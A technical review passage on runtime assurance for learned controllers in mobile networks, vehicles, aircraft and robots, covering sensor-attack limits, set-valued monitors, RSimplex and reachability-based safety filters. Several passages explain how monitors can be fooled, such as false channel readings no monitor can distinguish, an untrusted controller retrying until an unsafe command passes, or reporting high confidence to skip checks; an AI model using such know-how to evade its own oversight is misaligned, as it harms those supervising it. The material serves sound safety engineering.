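In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Yasser Al-Eryani applies this theory to mobile networks. A learned controller shifts traffic between cells, the areas that individual base stations serve, to save energy or prevent overload. It acts every 10 milliseconds to 1 second. A monitor tracks the load in each cell and hands control to a verified fallback when the load gets too far from its target. Much of the load data comes from reports sent by users' phones, so an attacker can buy phones and use them to send false reports.

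Cryptography can show that a report came from a particular phone and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that its content is true. A phone's owner can also cause a condition on purpose, for example by generating heavy traffic, and the phone can then report it truthfully. This kind of attack changes the real load, so the monitor can detect it and respond. When Al-Eryani simulated it, the network stayed safe with up to two extra sessions per period. With five, the network became overloaded because the fallback could not shed load fast enough, even though the monitor switched correctly.

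The theorems concern a stronger attacker, who can put any values on up to q measurement channels and can also influence the learned controller. They do not cover a compromised base station.

The state in this model lists each cell's deviation from its target load, where a deviation of 1 means overload. The monitor intervenes only when some cell's deviation exceeds a trigger level below 1. Al-Eryani assumes noiseless measurements and instantaneous switching. Under these assumptions, such a monitor keeps the network safe against every learned controller and every attack on up to q channels if and only if the network is 2q-sparse observable.

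The "if" direction combines two known results. The monitor can recover the true state despite the false channels, and the usual induction proof for runtime assurance then applies.

For the "only if" direction, suppose that the network is not 2q-sparse observable. Then some pattern of load affects the readings of at most 2q channels, however long the monitor watches. These channels can be divided into two groups of at most q. If the attacker controls one group, the same readings can have two explanations, as in the example of the car with two sensors. Either the pattern is real and the first group's readings are false, or the load is normal and the second group's readings are false. The monitor must not intervene when the load is normal, so it also does not intervene when the same readings come from overloading cells. The condition involves 2q channels instead of q because the attacker has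 to falsify only half of the channels that would reveal the pattern.

The proof holds for any monitor, even one with a perfect plant model, unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the attacker's strategy. An anomaly detector would not help either, because the readings are consistent with the harmless explanation.

Several assumptions make the attacker stronger than a real one might be. The learned controller must be able to push the load into the hidden pattern. In a simulated ring of six cells, it could do so when three cells had adjustable load, but not when only one or two did. The attacker also needs an accurate model of the network, because errors in the model leave traces on channels the attacker doesn't control. These traces exceeded the assumed noise level in 92% of random trials with a 1% error, and in 76% with a 0.5% error. Uncertainty about the network therefore provides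 some protection, but not a guarantee. However, the theorem also assumes that the attacker corrupts the same channels throughout. According to Al-Eryani, an attacker who changes channels can defeat systems that withstand a fixed attack.

Sparse observability is still necessary in a system with noise, because adding noise to both explanations leaves them indistinguishable. It is no longer sufficient, because unbounded random noise always has some small probability of making an unsafe state look safe. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) likewise limits the exact equivalence to systems without noise.

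### Observing only what safety depends on

A monitor needs only enough of the state to determine whether the system is safe. Suppose that safety depends on an output Hx, calculated from the state x. If two states fit the same readings and give the same Hx, the monitor does not need to distinguish them. This leads to a weaker condition, that the channels left after removing any 2q must still determine Hx. The vehicle with eight sensors meets this condition for its speed limit but not for its fence.

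Al-Eryani calculated how many corrupted channels the ring of six cells could tolerate under different definitions of safety. The ring had eight channels, six based on handset reports and two on counters inside base stations.

| Cells that the safety condition covers | Corrupted channels tolerated |
|---|---|
| All six, each separately | 1 |
| Three neighbouring cells | 1 |
| Three alternating cells | 1 |
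| Two cells on opposite sides | 2 |
| One cell | 2 |
| Total load of all six | 3 |

Total load does best because a hidden pattern can raise the load in some cells and lower it in others without changing the sum. But a network can have a normal total load while one cell is badly overloaded and another is almost empty, so a guarantee about the total is the wrong one for an operator who cares about every cell.

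In further calculations on 32 networks, using total load raised the number of tolerable channels in 78% of them, with a median gain of four. A condition on individual cells raised it in 56%, with a median gain of one. Neither change helped in networks where load passes along a one-way chain of cells.

The weaker condition is less new than the paper suggests. Tan and colleagues had already proved in 2024 that a controller can keep a linear system safe if the measurements left after removing any 2q sensors determine the safety-relevant output, provided a suitable barrier function exists. Their condition is mathematically equivalent to the one above, but Al-Eryani does not cite their work. The later paper adds a proof that a switching monitor needs the condition, and applies the condition to runtime assurance in a network.

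Applying these results requires a plant model, and small errors in that model can make the network look safer than it is. The hidden patterns in the ring exist because the ring is perfectly symmetrical. A model estimated from data is never perfectly symmetrical, so an exact mathematical test on it finds no hidden pattern. In the simulation, an error of 0.14% in the estimated model raised the calculated number of corrupted channels the network could tolerate from one to three, but the true number was still one. An operator who relied on the calculation would not know that the guarantee against two corrupted channels was void.

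The remedy is to measure how visible each pattern is, not just whether it is visible. A pattern that changes the readings by a billionth is observable in theory, but any real noise hides it. When Al-Eryani counted a pattern as observable only if its visibility exceeded 0.001, the estimated model gave the correct answer of one.

### Trusted counters

So far, the attacker could corrupt any channel. But an attacker who controls only phones can't write to a counter inside a base station, such as the count of connections it has admitted. If these trusted counters alone determine the state, the monitor can discard every handset report, however many are false.

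Two counters on opposite sides of the ring did not determine the state on their own. The network tolerated one corrupted channel, whether or not the counters were known to be trustworthy. With three counters, it tolerated two corrupted channels if the attacker could choose any channel, and all six handset channels if the attacker could reach only those. A fourth and fifth counter could not improve the handset-only result, because there were no more handset channels to corrupt.

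Two counters in neighbouring cells tolerated two corrupted channels, while two in opposite cells tolerated only one. The reverse could be true on a network with a different layout, so an operator has to calculate the best placement. Al-Eryani shows that choosing the cheapest set of counters is a version of the minimum hitting set problem, which is hard to solve in general. However, a simple method that adds one counter at a time found the best solution in all five cases tested.

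The division into trusted and untrusted channels is also too simple. A base station may correctly calculate an average from reports that an attacker chose, so the average is unreliable even though nobody forged it. The model can allow for this by limiting how far the attacker can shift each channel. The network in the example tolerated a shift of about 0.13 on every handset channel, with a trigger level of 0.3. Nobody has measured these limits in a real network.

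Some recent proposals for networks with several learned controllers, or agents, use no trusted measurements. Instead, a monitor compares the agents' messages and lowers its trust in any agent whose report differs from what the others expect. If the agents all receive false data, they can agree and still be wrong. Al-Eryani built a monitor of this kind for five agents. When one agent made an error of its own, the monitor cut that agent's trust score from 1.00 to 0.02. When an attack misled the agents consistently, no score fell below 0.48, although the network had become overloaded.

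### Acting on every consistent state

When several states fit the readings, a set-valued monitor calculates all of them and intervenes if any one lies beyond the trigger level. With readings of 27 m and 33 m, the car would brake. GUARDIAN, the filter for the taxiing aircraft, similarly checks a command against every state in a box. The states that a set-valued monitor calculates, however, may be far apart, with no possible states between them.

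The set-valued monitor can't miss a dangerous state as long as its set contains the true state. Al-Eryani compared it with other monitors on the six-cell ring with two false channels, one more than the ring can tolerate. The deviation limit was 1.

| What the monitor does | Peak deviation | Fallback takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts one consistent state, which the attacker selects | 52.9 | Never |
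| Fits a single state to all readings by least squares | 0.770 | Step 14 |
| Intervenes whenever the consistent states disagree | 0.228 | Step 5 |
| Intervenes if any consistent state is beyond the trigger level | 0.580 | Step 13 |
| Same, but uses states from the start of the measurement period | 18.5 | Step 18 |

In the first row, the estimate was 65 times too small when the network left the safe set at step 16. The last row shows that a correct set of states is of little use if it is out of date. It goes out of date because reconstructing a state takes several measurements, and the load keeps changing in the meantime.

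In the second row, least squares, which Al-Eryani says engineers normally use, kept the network safe. The attack was aimed at a monitor that selects one consistent state and relies on it, so this result does not prove that least squares would withstand an attack designed against it. Still, the result makes the figure of 52.9 weak evidence of how ordinary monitors would perform. The figure also has no physical meaning, because the simulation used a linear model in which some deviations grow by 48% per step without control and no capacity limit stops them.

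The set-valued monitor also shows what the theorem's condition on the monitor is for. Any monitor can avoid missing a danger by intervening often enough. Sparse observability decides whether it can do so without interrupting a network that is operating normally. For measurements with limited noise, Al-Eryani gives a formula. Suppose that the learned controller should be allowed to run whenever the safety-relevant deviation is at most τ₀, and that the trigger level is τ. Let v be the limit on the total noise over the measurement period. Let γ measure how strongly the least visible safety-relevant pattern still shows in the readings after the removal of any 2q channels. Two states that fit the same readings can then differ by at most 2v/γ in their safety-relevant output. The monitor never interrupts a permitted operation if and only if this difference fits between the two levels:

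2v/γ ≤ τ − τ₀.

In the example, γ was 0.913, τ was 0.3 and τ₀ was 0.2, so the network could tolerate noise of up to about 0.046. As γ approaches zero, the possible states move further apart. An attacker can then keep the fallback in control permanently.

Even above this threshold, an attacker who can bring the load up to the trigger level can force the fallback to take over at any time. For a network that saves energy, this may mean only a higher electricity bill. The harm would be much greater for a car whose fallback is to stop, because stopping on a motorway is itself dangerous.

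The guarantee also needs a fallback that works under the same uncertainty. Al-Eryani assumes the fallback can restore the load from any recoverable state. But a fallback that reads the same corrupted channels could not determine which of two patterns to correct, and relieving the wrong cells could make the overload worse. Intervening in time does not help if nobody knows which correction to make, as with the drifting system described by Nanayakkara and colleagues.

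The paper is a preprint by one author, who works for the company NeuroBazar, and all its tests are simulations. The code was not yet public, but the author offered it on request. Al-Eryani says that readers should rely on the mechanisms, not the exact numbers from six cells. That seems right, because the central argument rests on a theorem that others proved more than a decade ago, and a reader can follow the remaining steps. However, the conclusion states one claim too strongly. It says that the set-valued monitor cannot miss a danger at any noise level, but the proofs require either that the noise stay within its limit or that the calculation not reject the true state by mistake.

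### Finding one command for all possible states

Safety filters for systems under attack address the fallback problem more directly, by looking for a command that is safe in every state consistent with the sensor readings. Tan and colleagues tested this in 2024 on the simulated vehicle with eight sensors, three of which gave false readings. Four starting states fitted the readings. The filter chose commands that satisfied the barrier condition for all four, and the vehicle stayed within its limits even though the filter never identified the true state. Their guarantee assumes that such a command exists at every step.

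Finding all the consistent states can take a lot of computation. The direct method tries every combination of sensors that might be correct. With 50 sensors, of which ten may be false, there are about ten billion combinations. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, note that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. When there are enough correct sensors for each part of the state, the computer can divide the problem into smaller ones and take a majority vote in each. With fewer, false measurements may be in the majority. For this case, they propose calculating a cautious limit on the command directly from the measurements, without reconstructing the state. This is faster but restricts the controller more than necessary.

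Al-Eryani offers a shortcut for calculating, before deployment, how many false channels a network can tolerate. For a network of 500 cells, the calculation took 183 seconds, whereas trying every combination would require about 10¹⁴⁹ tests. The shortcut does not speed up the reconstruction that the monitor has to perform while the network is running.

The best experimental evidence comes from drones. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) extended the filter to sensors with limited noise. For each combination of sensors that might be correct, the computer finds the state that best fits their readings. If even that state requires more noise than the limit allows, the computer discards the combination. Otherwise, it keeps a small region around the state, because noise prevents an exact answer. The command must be safe everywhere in all the remaining regions. In flight tests,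 a real drone under a sensor attack behaved unsafely without the filter and stayed safe with it.

The theoretical limits remain despite these tests. The filter treats the drone as a simple linear system that follows velocity commands with a short lag, and leaves the rest to the drone's own flight controller. The proof of safety assumes that an acceptable command always exists, which Tan and his co-authors say is difficult to verify in general. When the filter found no such command, the drone received an order to stop. Stopping is sensible inside a fence, but the flight controller needs a correct velocity measurement to do it.

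### A limit for every admission rule

The indistinguishable states in these examples are an extreme case. More often, the readings give some information about the true state, but not enough for certainty. Wan and colleagues derived a limit that covers both cases and does not require a linear system. It applies to any rule that uses data to decide whether to allow a proposed command.

Take a command that is safe in one state and unsafe in another. For the car, this could be holding its speed when the wall is at 33 m or at 27 m. Three numbers describe the situation:

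- α is the probability that the rule wrongly admits the command in the unsafe state.
- β is the probability that it needlessly rejects the command in the safe state.
- δ is the total variation distance between the data from the two states. It is 0 if the data are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap.

Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The result follows because the rule uses only the data, and no event's probability differs by more than δ between the two states. If the rule admits the command with probability α in the unsafe state, it does so with probability at most α + δ in the safe state, and therefore rejects the command there with probability at least 1 − α − δ.

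If the data are identical in the safe and unsafe states, δ is 0. A rule that admits at most 1% of unsafe commands must then reject at least 99% of safe ones. This is the mobile network's trade-off between safety and availability, expressed in probabilities.

Ordinary noise is much less of an obstacle. Suppose the car has one correct distance sensor whose random error has a standard deviation of 3 m. For walls at 27 m and 33 m, δ is 0.68, so a rule with 1% unsafe admissions must reject at least 31% of safe commands. That figure is only a minimum, and the best possible rule rejects 63%. But if the car can average nine independent readings, the random error shrinks enough that the best rule rejects only about 0.01%. Against the attacker who controls one of two exact sensors, δ stays at 0 however many readings the car takes, because the two states produce the same data.

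An uncertain system can still be safe despite the inequality. An engineer can sometimes show before deployment that the dangerous state will never occur, for example because the car operates only where no wall stands within 30 m of its path. The monitor can also admit only commands that are safe in both states, as the set-valued methods do. But it cannot determine from the data which of the two states is the true one.

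### Retries and certified sets of commands

The monitor that Wan and colleagues describe, which wrongly admits 5% of unsafe commands, protects less well when the untrusted controller can retry. The chance that at least one of k unsafe proposals gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ,

which gives the earlier figures of 40% for ten tries and 92% for fifty, provided that the monitor's errors are independent. If it makes the same error for every proposal, retrying does not increase the risk, which stays at 5%. In the worst case, each error affects a different proposal, so that the probabilities add up to 50% after ten tries and 100% after twenty. A designer who doesn't know how the errors are related has to allow for this worst case.

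Wan and colleagues propose that the monitor should calculate the whole set of permitted commands before it considers any proposal. In the car, it might calculate that any acceleration up to 2 m/s² is safe. If that limit is correct, no unsafe command can pass, however many commands the untrusted controller proposes. If the limit is too high, an unsafe command may pass, but further proposals do not create new errors. The worst possible controller would find an unsafe command whenever the set contained one, so the highest probability of executing an unsafe command is exactly the probability that the set contains one.

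Many existing designs already work like this. A control barrier function defines a set of permitted commands at each instant, so retries do not weaken it as long as the state estimate and the plant model are correct. Retries are dangerous when a monitor judges each proposal with a separate statistical test, such as a learned model that scores commands. A monitor can also lose the benefit of a certified set if it skips the check when the untrusted controller reports high confidence, because a controller that always reports high confidence is never checked.

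Risk still accumulates over time with certified sets, because the monitor calculates a new set at every decision and the general bound adds up the probabilities of error. At ten decisions a second, there are 36,000 in an hour. To keep the total below 1% over that hour, each set's error probability could be at most about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is hard to demonstrate with tests.

The monitor can avoid this sum by using a region of possible states that contains the true state throughout the run with a stated probability, and permitting only commands that are safe for every state in the region. If the monitor determines which commands are safe without random sampling, this step adds no risk. The total risk is then the probability that the true state ever leaves the region, plus any risk remaining in the design-time proof.

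The region must contain the true values of all quantities at once. If a system tracks 13 independent quantities and gives each a 95% interval, the probability that all 13 intervals are correct is only 51%. The region must also be correct for every untrusted controller, and a conformal bound based on data from only one controller does not ensure this. Under a sensor attack, a region that allows only for random noise may not contain the true state. It would have to include every state that fits the readings with up to q channels false, and there may be no command that is safe for all of those states.

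Wan and colleagues label their paper a draft, version 0.5, and it contains no experiments. Readers can check the inequality and the retry formula by hand, so these limits matter more for the proposal's practical value. The paper leaves open how to calculate the set of safe commands for a real system, and it gives no figures for how often a monitor that certifies whole sets would have to fall back.

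## Controllers and drones outside their assumed dynamics

A monitor with perfect sensors can still act too late if it predicts the system's motion wrongly, as in the example of the car with half-strength brakes.

Many plant models have the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u + w,

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state x, u is the command, and w stands for everything the other terms leave out. The safety proof allows for any w up to the disturbance bound. That proof can fail in two ways. A gust or a slope can exceed the bound although f and g are right, or damage, lost motor power or a change in friction can alter f or g. In both cases the true recoverable set is smaller than the computed one, so the monitor waits too long.

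Mathematically, an engineer can treat any difference between the real system and the model as a disturbance w, but damage behaves differently from slopes and gusts. A slope acts on the car whether or not it is braking. With half-strength brakes, w is zero while the car cruises and 4 m/s² during full braking, so the error appears only when the fallback uses the brakes. Damage also remains after a gust would have passed. A larger bound on w is a sensible way to handle gusts, but damage may require a different fallback.

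### Why a verified fallback can fail after damage

The original Simplex architecture protects against faults in the untrusted controller's software. Its designers use one plant model to verify the fallback controller and calculate the states it can recover from. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) point out in *RSimplex* that physical damage makes both results out of date.

The RSimplex paper gives the example of a pendulum balanced upright on a cart. Damage to the wheels raises the friction, so the same motor force moves the cart less and tips the pendulum differently. The fallback controller may be free of programming errors and still send commands that suit only the undamaged cart. Conventional fault-tolerant controllers can compensate for such damage, but they are designed on the assumption that their own software works. RSimplex is meant for when software and hardware fail together. It adds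 an uncertainty monitor, which estimates how far the real system departs from the model, and a fallback that uses such an estimate to correct its commands.

### Measuring what the model leaves out

RSimplex starts from a linear model,

ẋ = Ax + Bu + σ,

in which A and B are known matrices and σ is the unknown part. Rearranging gives σ = ẋ − Ax − Bu. Calculating this directly would mean differentiating the measurements, which amplifies noise. The uncertainty monitor instead computes a smoothed version of σ with a low-pass filter, which passes slow changes and weakens fast ones. A step of integration by parts removes the derivative, so the monitor needs only the state and the command.

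Wang and colleagues prove that the monitor's output exactly equals the smoothed σ, whatever commands the untrusted controller sends. A software fault therefore cannot mask physical damage or be mistaken for it.

The alarm threshold comes from the undamaged system, for which

|σ| ≤ l₀|x| + b₀

with known constants l₀ and b₀. Passing this limit through the same filter gives a threshold that changes with the state. If the output exceeds it, the system can't be in its normal condition, and RSimplex switches to the fallback even if the state is still far from danger. This makes the uncertainty monitor an assumption monitor for the plant model.

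Suppose the road begins to slope downhill, adding 1 m/s², and the untrusted controller eases off the throttle to hold the car at 20 m/s. The trigger condition does not detect the slope, but an uncertainty monitor would detect that the car is not slowing down as it should with so little throttle. With a filter time constant of 0.1 s and a threshold of 0.5 m/s², it would raise an alarm after about 0.07 s. It would not detect weak brakes until the car used them. RSimplex's guarantees exclude that case because they assume that no sensor or actuator fails.

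### A fallback that corrects for damage

An ordinary linear fallback sends the command Kx, where K is a fixed matrix. The robust fallback in RSimplex sends

u = Kx − σ̂,

where σ̂ is the monitor's estimate, so it cancels most of the unexplained motion. The cancellation is incomplete because the filter lags behind sudden changes. Wang and colleagues prove that the real state nevertheless stays within a distance ε of an ideal, undamaged system that starts from the same point:

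ε = δ₁(ρ + b_max/L_max) / (1 − δ₁).

Here ρ limits the size of the ideal state, and b_max and L_max are the largest values of the two uncertainty constants over all types of damage considered. The number δ₁ measures how much of the uncertainty escapes cancellation. As δ₁ approaches 1, ε grows without limit.

This distance, ε, determines when the monitor must switch. The ideal system stays inside an ellipse that fits within the safe set. The designer shrinks the ellipse by ε, and the monitor switches when the state reaches the edge of the smaller ellipse while moving outwards. From then on, the ideal state stays inside the smaller ellipse, and the real state, which is always within ε of the ideal one, stays inside the larger ellipse.

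For the aircraft model in their simulations, the larger ellipse has half-axes of about 2.3 and 5.1 in the paper's units. An ε of 1 would leave a smaller ellipse with a third of the area, and an ε above 2.3 would leave nothing. A faster filter or stronger feedback reduces ε, but both can make the system less stable, and very strong feedback can flatten the ellipse until no usable region remains. Wang and colleagues therefore propose several fallbacks, each with its own ellipse. The untrusted controller may operate anywhere in the union of these ellipses, and the monitor selects a fallback whose ellipse contains the current state.

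### Simulated damage to an aircraft

The RSimplex experiments simulated an aircraft's angle of attack and pitch rate. In the first test of the uncertainty monitor, a fault tripled the size of each term in the normal uncertainty. Wang and colleagues repeated this 5,000 times with different starting states and fault times, and the monitor detected 99.9% of the faults within 0.2 s.

A fault that oscillated 150 times a second went undetected because the filter let through only about a tenth of an oscillation that fast, which kept the output below the threshold even though the uncertainty had tripled. Wang and colleagues argue that if the state diverges, it will reach the edge of the ellipse and trigger the ordinary switch. Recovery then takes longer. Such a fast oscillation also reverses before it can move the aircraft far, which makes failing to detect it less serious.

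In a combined test, a software fault produced random commands starting at 0.25 s. The uncertainty monitor correctly did not respond to it, and the ellipse rule switched to the fallback at 0.56 s. Physical faults followed at 1 s and 2 s, the second with oscillations ten times their normal size. The state briefly left the smaller ellipse but stayed inside the larger one, consistent with the proof.

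These results support the theory but do not show how well it would suit a damaged aircraft. The tests were all simulated, and the faults fitted the model's assumptions apart from the details each test varied. The proof also requires the designer to know l and b in advance for every type of damage. An engineer can measure these constants on an intact aircraft but would struggle to determine them for a future collision. RSimplex therefore allows for errors in the plant model, but only up to a known amount. If damage causes a larger error, the alarm sounds and the fallback takes over as they would for milder damage, and neither switching rule distinguishes the two cases.

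### Simplex on four-legged robots

A change of ground can alter a walking robot's dynamics even if the robot is undamaged. A robot that steps from soil onto ice cannot push itself sideways as hard as its model predicts. Sha and co-authors have adapted Simplex for four-legged robots whose learned controllers keep training during operation. In *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments*, Cai, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue that a fallback with a fixed model becomes unreliable in such terrain, and they tested an alternative on a simulated Unitree Go2.

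The robot's speed had to stay within 0.4 m/s of its target and its body height within 0.15 m. The switch to the fallback worked as follows:

1. The monitor intervened when an error reached 70% of its limit, which is 0.28 m/s for speed or 0.105 m for height. The remaining 30% allowed for the switching delay.
2. The fallback updated its plant model from the latest sensor readings.
3. It calculated new feedback gains for that model and aimed to reduce the error to 15% of its value at the switch.
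4. After ten time steps the learned controller took over again. It also trained on the fallback's recorded actions.

For the proofs, the paper refers to *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024).

In the published equations, the model update changes only the matrix that describes the body's orientation, based on sensor readings. The equations do not include friction, so the effect of ice falls into the unmodelled remainder, whose size the proof limits by assumption. The safety limits on speed and height do not rule out collisions. After 1,500 training episodes, the robot struck an obstacle without falling or breaking either limit.

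Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, moved a similar design to a real robot. Their safety argument amounts to a budget for model error. Let V measure the squared distance from the fallback's target, scaled so that the proof covers V up to 1. Their design conditions imply that at each step

next V ≤ αV + (1 + 1/φ)κ,

where κ limits the model error, φ is a positive design constant, and α is below 1 because the fallback reduces the distance. If α is 0.8, the value that Cai and colleagues used, V can settle at up to five times the added term. An added term of 0.1 keeps V at 0.5 or below in the long run. With 0.25 the calculation allows V to reach 1.25, which is outside the region that the proof covers.

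Mao and colleagues concede that nobody can guarantee the limit κ in unpredictable conditions such as snow squalls. They add a mechanism that estimates the model error during operation and adjusts the fallback's commands to offset it, much as RSimplex does, but no adjustment can give the robot more grip than the ice provides.

Learned controllers that had performed well in simulation exceeded the safety limits on the real robot, even though they had been trained with random variations in friction and delay. With the fallback active, the robot stayed within its limits and also withstood combinations of kicks, side pushes, a payload of about 4 pounds dropped on its back, corrupted commands and a computing fault. When Mao and colleagues switched the fallback off after 20 training episodes of 15 seconds each, the learned controller remained safe. These tests took place indoors, and the paper presents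 the disturbance tests as videos, with no count of trials or failures.

They tested ice only in simulation, on a course that led from flat ground to uneven, slippery terrain:

| Design | Outcome | Waypoints reached | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier form of runtime assurance | Fell | 2 | – |
| Neural Simplex, an earlier Simplex design for learned controllers | Collided | 2 | – |
| Real-DRL's fallback alone | Reached the goal | 4 | 55.5 s |
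| Real-DRL | Reached the goal | 4 | 45.3 s |

The first two rows are evidence that a fallback can fail when the ground differs from its model. They are weak evidence about how often this happens, because the table gives one outcome per design and the developers of the winning design built the course.

### How a disturbance bound enters the calculation

In the second kind of failure, the equations are right but the disturbance is too large. Hobbs and colleagues recommend models with an explicit uncertain term for systems that deviate from their equations. Two members of that team, Abate and Coogan, worked out such a method in detail in *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances* (2020) and applied it to a platoon of three vehicles.

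Each vehicle's speed x changes according to

ẋ = −x + a + w, with −0.1 ≤ w ≤ 0.1,

where a is the commanded acceleration, −x represents friction, and the paper gives no physical units apart from time in seconds. The distance between neighbours must stay below 8. The fallback pulls neighbouring vehicles together like springs, and within a small region around the desired formation it can hold them there despite any permitted disturbance.

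Outside that region, the safety filter has to establish that the fallback could bring the platoon back. It can't simulate every possible sequence of disturbances, because there are infinitely many. It calculates a box that contains all the states the platoon could reach. The lower corner x̲ and the upper corner x̄ of the box move according to

dx̲/dt = d(x̲, w̲, x̄, w̄) and dx̄/dt = d(x̄, w̄, x̲, w̲),

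where w̲ and w̄ are the lowest and highest disturbances. The function d is a version of the plant model that picks the extreme value of each influence. To find the smallest possible gap between two vehicles, for example, it combines the lowest speed of the one in front with the highest speed of the one behind. A single simulation with twice as many variables therefore covers every permitted disturbance.

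Let h be a function that is zero or more inside the small region. The filter calculates

Ψ(x) = max over times τ up to T of [min over the corners of the box at τ of h].

If Ψ is zero or more, there is a moment within the horizon T at which every possible state lies in the small region. Checking the corners is enough because h is concave, so its lowest value in a box occurs at a corner. Abate and Coogan used a horizon of 1 s and checked separately that every state from which the platoon can return to the small region in that time is safe. The filter looks for a command that satisfies a barrier condition on Ψ under every permitted disturbance, and switches to the fallback if it finds none.

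The bound of 0.1 determines the size of the box. In one second without any control, a steady push of that size could change a vehicle's speed by 0.063, and opposite pushes on two neighbours could change the gap between them by 0.074. If the real pushes were 0.5, the gap could change by 0.37. The filter would still calculate the smaller box, because the bound is a constant in its program.

The platoon left the small region during a four-second simulation but stayed safe. The simulation did not model collisions, so the vehicles could pass through one another. Each optimisation took 0.54 s on average, while the simulation needed a new command every 0.01 s.

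### Two drones and a very small bound

In *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022) made the method fast enough for flight. They flew two 700-gram quadrotors in the same vertical plane. The model's eight state variables were two velocities and a roll angle for each drone, and the horizontal and vertical distances between them. The fallback again acted like springs, drawing the drones towards a separation of 1 m both horizontally and vertically.

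Real drones also move out of the plane and turn about other axes, and their motors respond with a lag. Llanes and colleagues added six disturbance terms to stand in for such unmodelled effects:

| Quantity | Disturbance bound |
|---|---|
| Horizontal acceleration of each drone | ±0.0000005 m/s² |
| Vertical acceleration of each drone | ±0.0001 m/s² |
| Roll rate of each drone | ±0.00001 rad/s |

They attribute the roll-rate term mainly to an offset between the centre of gravity and the centre of thrust. They give no measurement or calculation that yields the three values.

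The values are far too small for their purpose. For a 700-gram drone, the horizontal bound corresponds to a force equal to the weight of about 36 micrograms. A 1% thrust error in hovering flight produces a vertical acceleration of about 0.1 m/s², a thousand times the vertical bound. If a drone that should roll at 1 rad/s rolls at 0.99 rad/s, that error is also a thousand times its bound. Such errors are likely because the model assumes that the drones reach the commanded thrust and roll rate instantly.

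In the flight experiment, the drones took off and settled at the safe separation. An unsafe controller then commanded both to fly to the same point. The filter changed the commands and kept the drones apart, and Ψ fell gradually towards zero but stayed positive. Most calculations took 2.5 to 3 ms, so the filter could easily run 100 times a second. Much of the reduction in computation time came from searching for the best return time near the previous one, with only nine sample points in the 1 s horizon.

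The flight shows that a small onboard computer can calculate the boxes in time and that the filter can prevent a collision on real hardware. It is weak evidence of protection against disturbances, because Llanes and colleagues report no wind, added weight or deliberate push, and motion-capture cameras supplied accurate positions. The flight's success also doesn't show that the disturbances stayed within their bounds, because the filter recalculated everything from fresh measurements 100 times a second, which corrects many errors before they grow. The real errors very probably exceeded the bounds throughout, in which case the formal guarantee was void even though nothing went wrong.

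A better test would record the difference between predicted and actual accelerations, as the uncertainty monitor in RSimplex does, and set the bound from those data. It would then add known disturbances, first within the bound and then beyond it. Adding drones is harder because the filter evaluates h at every corner of the box. Eight variables give 256 corners, and each additional variable doubles that number.

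### Safety that degrades gradually

A safety proof for disturbances of up to 0.1 does not apply at 0.101, but real systems rarely go from safe to unsafe so abruptly. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) develops a guarantee that weakens as the disturbance grows. *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021) calls this property "disturbance-to-state safety" instead, because "input" could also mean a command, and traces controllers with the property back to 2006.

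The guarantee uses a family of sets, one for each disturbance size δ. As *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) defines it, a system that starts in the set for δ stays there as long as no disturbance exceeds δ. The sets grow with δ, and the set for δ = 0 is the original one. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) includes an example in which the growth has a simple formula. With a constant tuning parameter ε, the guarantee is

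h ≥ −εδ² / (4α),

where h is the barrier function and α is the constant in the linear barrier condition, written γ in the car example.

The formula follows from an extra term in the filter. Let s be the rate at which a disturbance of size 1 can change h. The filter requires the predicted rate of change of h to be at least −αh + s²/ε. A disturbance of size δ can lower the actual rate by at most sδ, so

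dh/dt ≥ −αh + s²/ε − sδ ≥ −αh − εδ²/4.

The second step holds because s²/ε − sδ + εδ²/4 is a perfect square, so it cannot be negative. Once h falls to −εδ²/(4α), the right-hand side is zero, so h cannot fall further.

Suppose a drone must not cross a line, h is its distance from the line, and the filter sets its speed through the air. Wind adds its own speed δ towards the line. With α = 1 per second, the guarantee is as follows:

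| Wind towards the line | ε = 2 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays at least 0.5 m short | Stays at least 1 m short |
| 1 m/s | At most 0.5 m past | At most 0.25 m past |
| 2 m/s | At most 2 m past | At most 1 m past |
| 4 m/s | At most 8 m past | At most 4 m past |

Doubling the wind quadruples the distance in the guarantee. Halving ε halves that distance, but the drone then has to stay further from the line in calm air. The figures are upper limits, and in this example they are loose in strong wind. With ε = 2 and a 4 m/s wind, the drone would actually go at most 3.5 m past the line. Designers can also let ε vary with h, which gives them more control over how quickly safety degrades.

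This is a better guarantee than one that ends at the bound, but it doesn't remove the bound. An operator who doesn't know the maximum wind speed can't tell which row of the table applies. The 2018 definition requires the disturbance to stay below a constant, and *Barrier States Theory for Safety-Critical Multi-Objective Control* (2023) notes that a large enough disturbance can end the guarantee.

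The derivation also assumes that the drone can carry out any command the filter requires. If its top airspeed is 3 m/s, a steady 4 m/s wind carries it across the line at 1 m/s for as long as the wind lasts, and the limit of 8 m no longer applies. The formula also assumes that f and g are correct. If a damaged propeller makes the drone turn when it should move away from the line, the error grows with the strength of the command, and a fixed δ may not cover it.

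Gradual degradation also helps less near a wall than in an open field. Near a wall, the designer has to move the line back by the distance in the table, which again requires an estimate of the strongest wind.

### What large bounds cost

A designer who doubts a bound can increase it, but the system is then allowed to operate in fewer states. Suppose a car can see 50 m ahead, has a switching delay of 0.1 s and brakes at 8 m/s². If nothing reduces its braking, it is allowed to travel at up to 27.5 m/s. If the designer allows for disturbances that take 4 m/s² off the braking, the limit falls to 19.6 m/s. With an allowance of 7 m/s² the limit is 9.9 m/s, and with 8 m/s² the car is not allowed to move at all.

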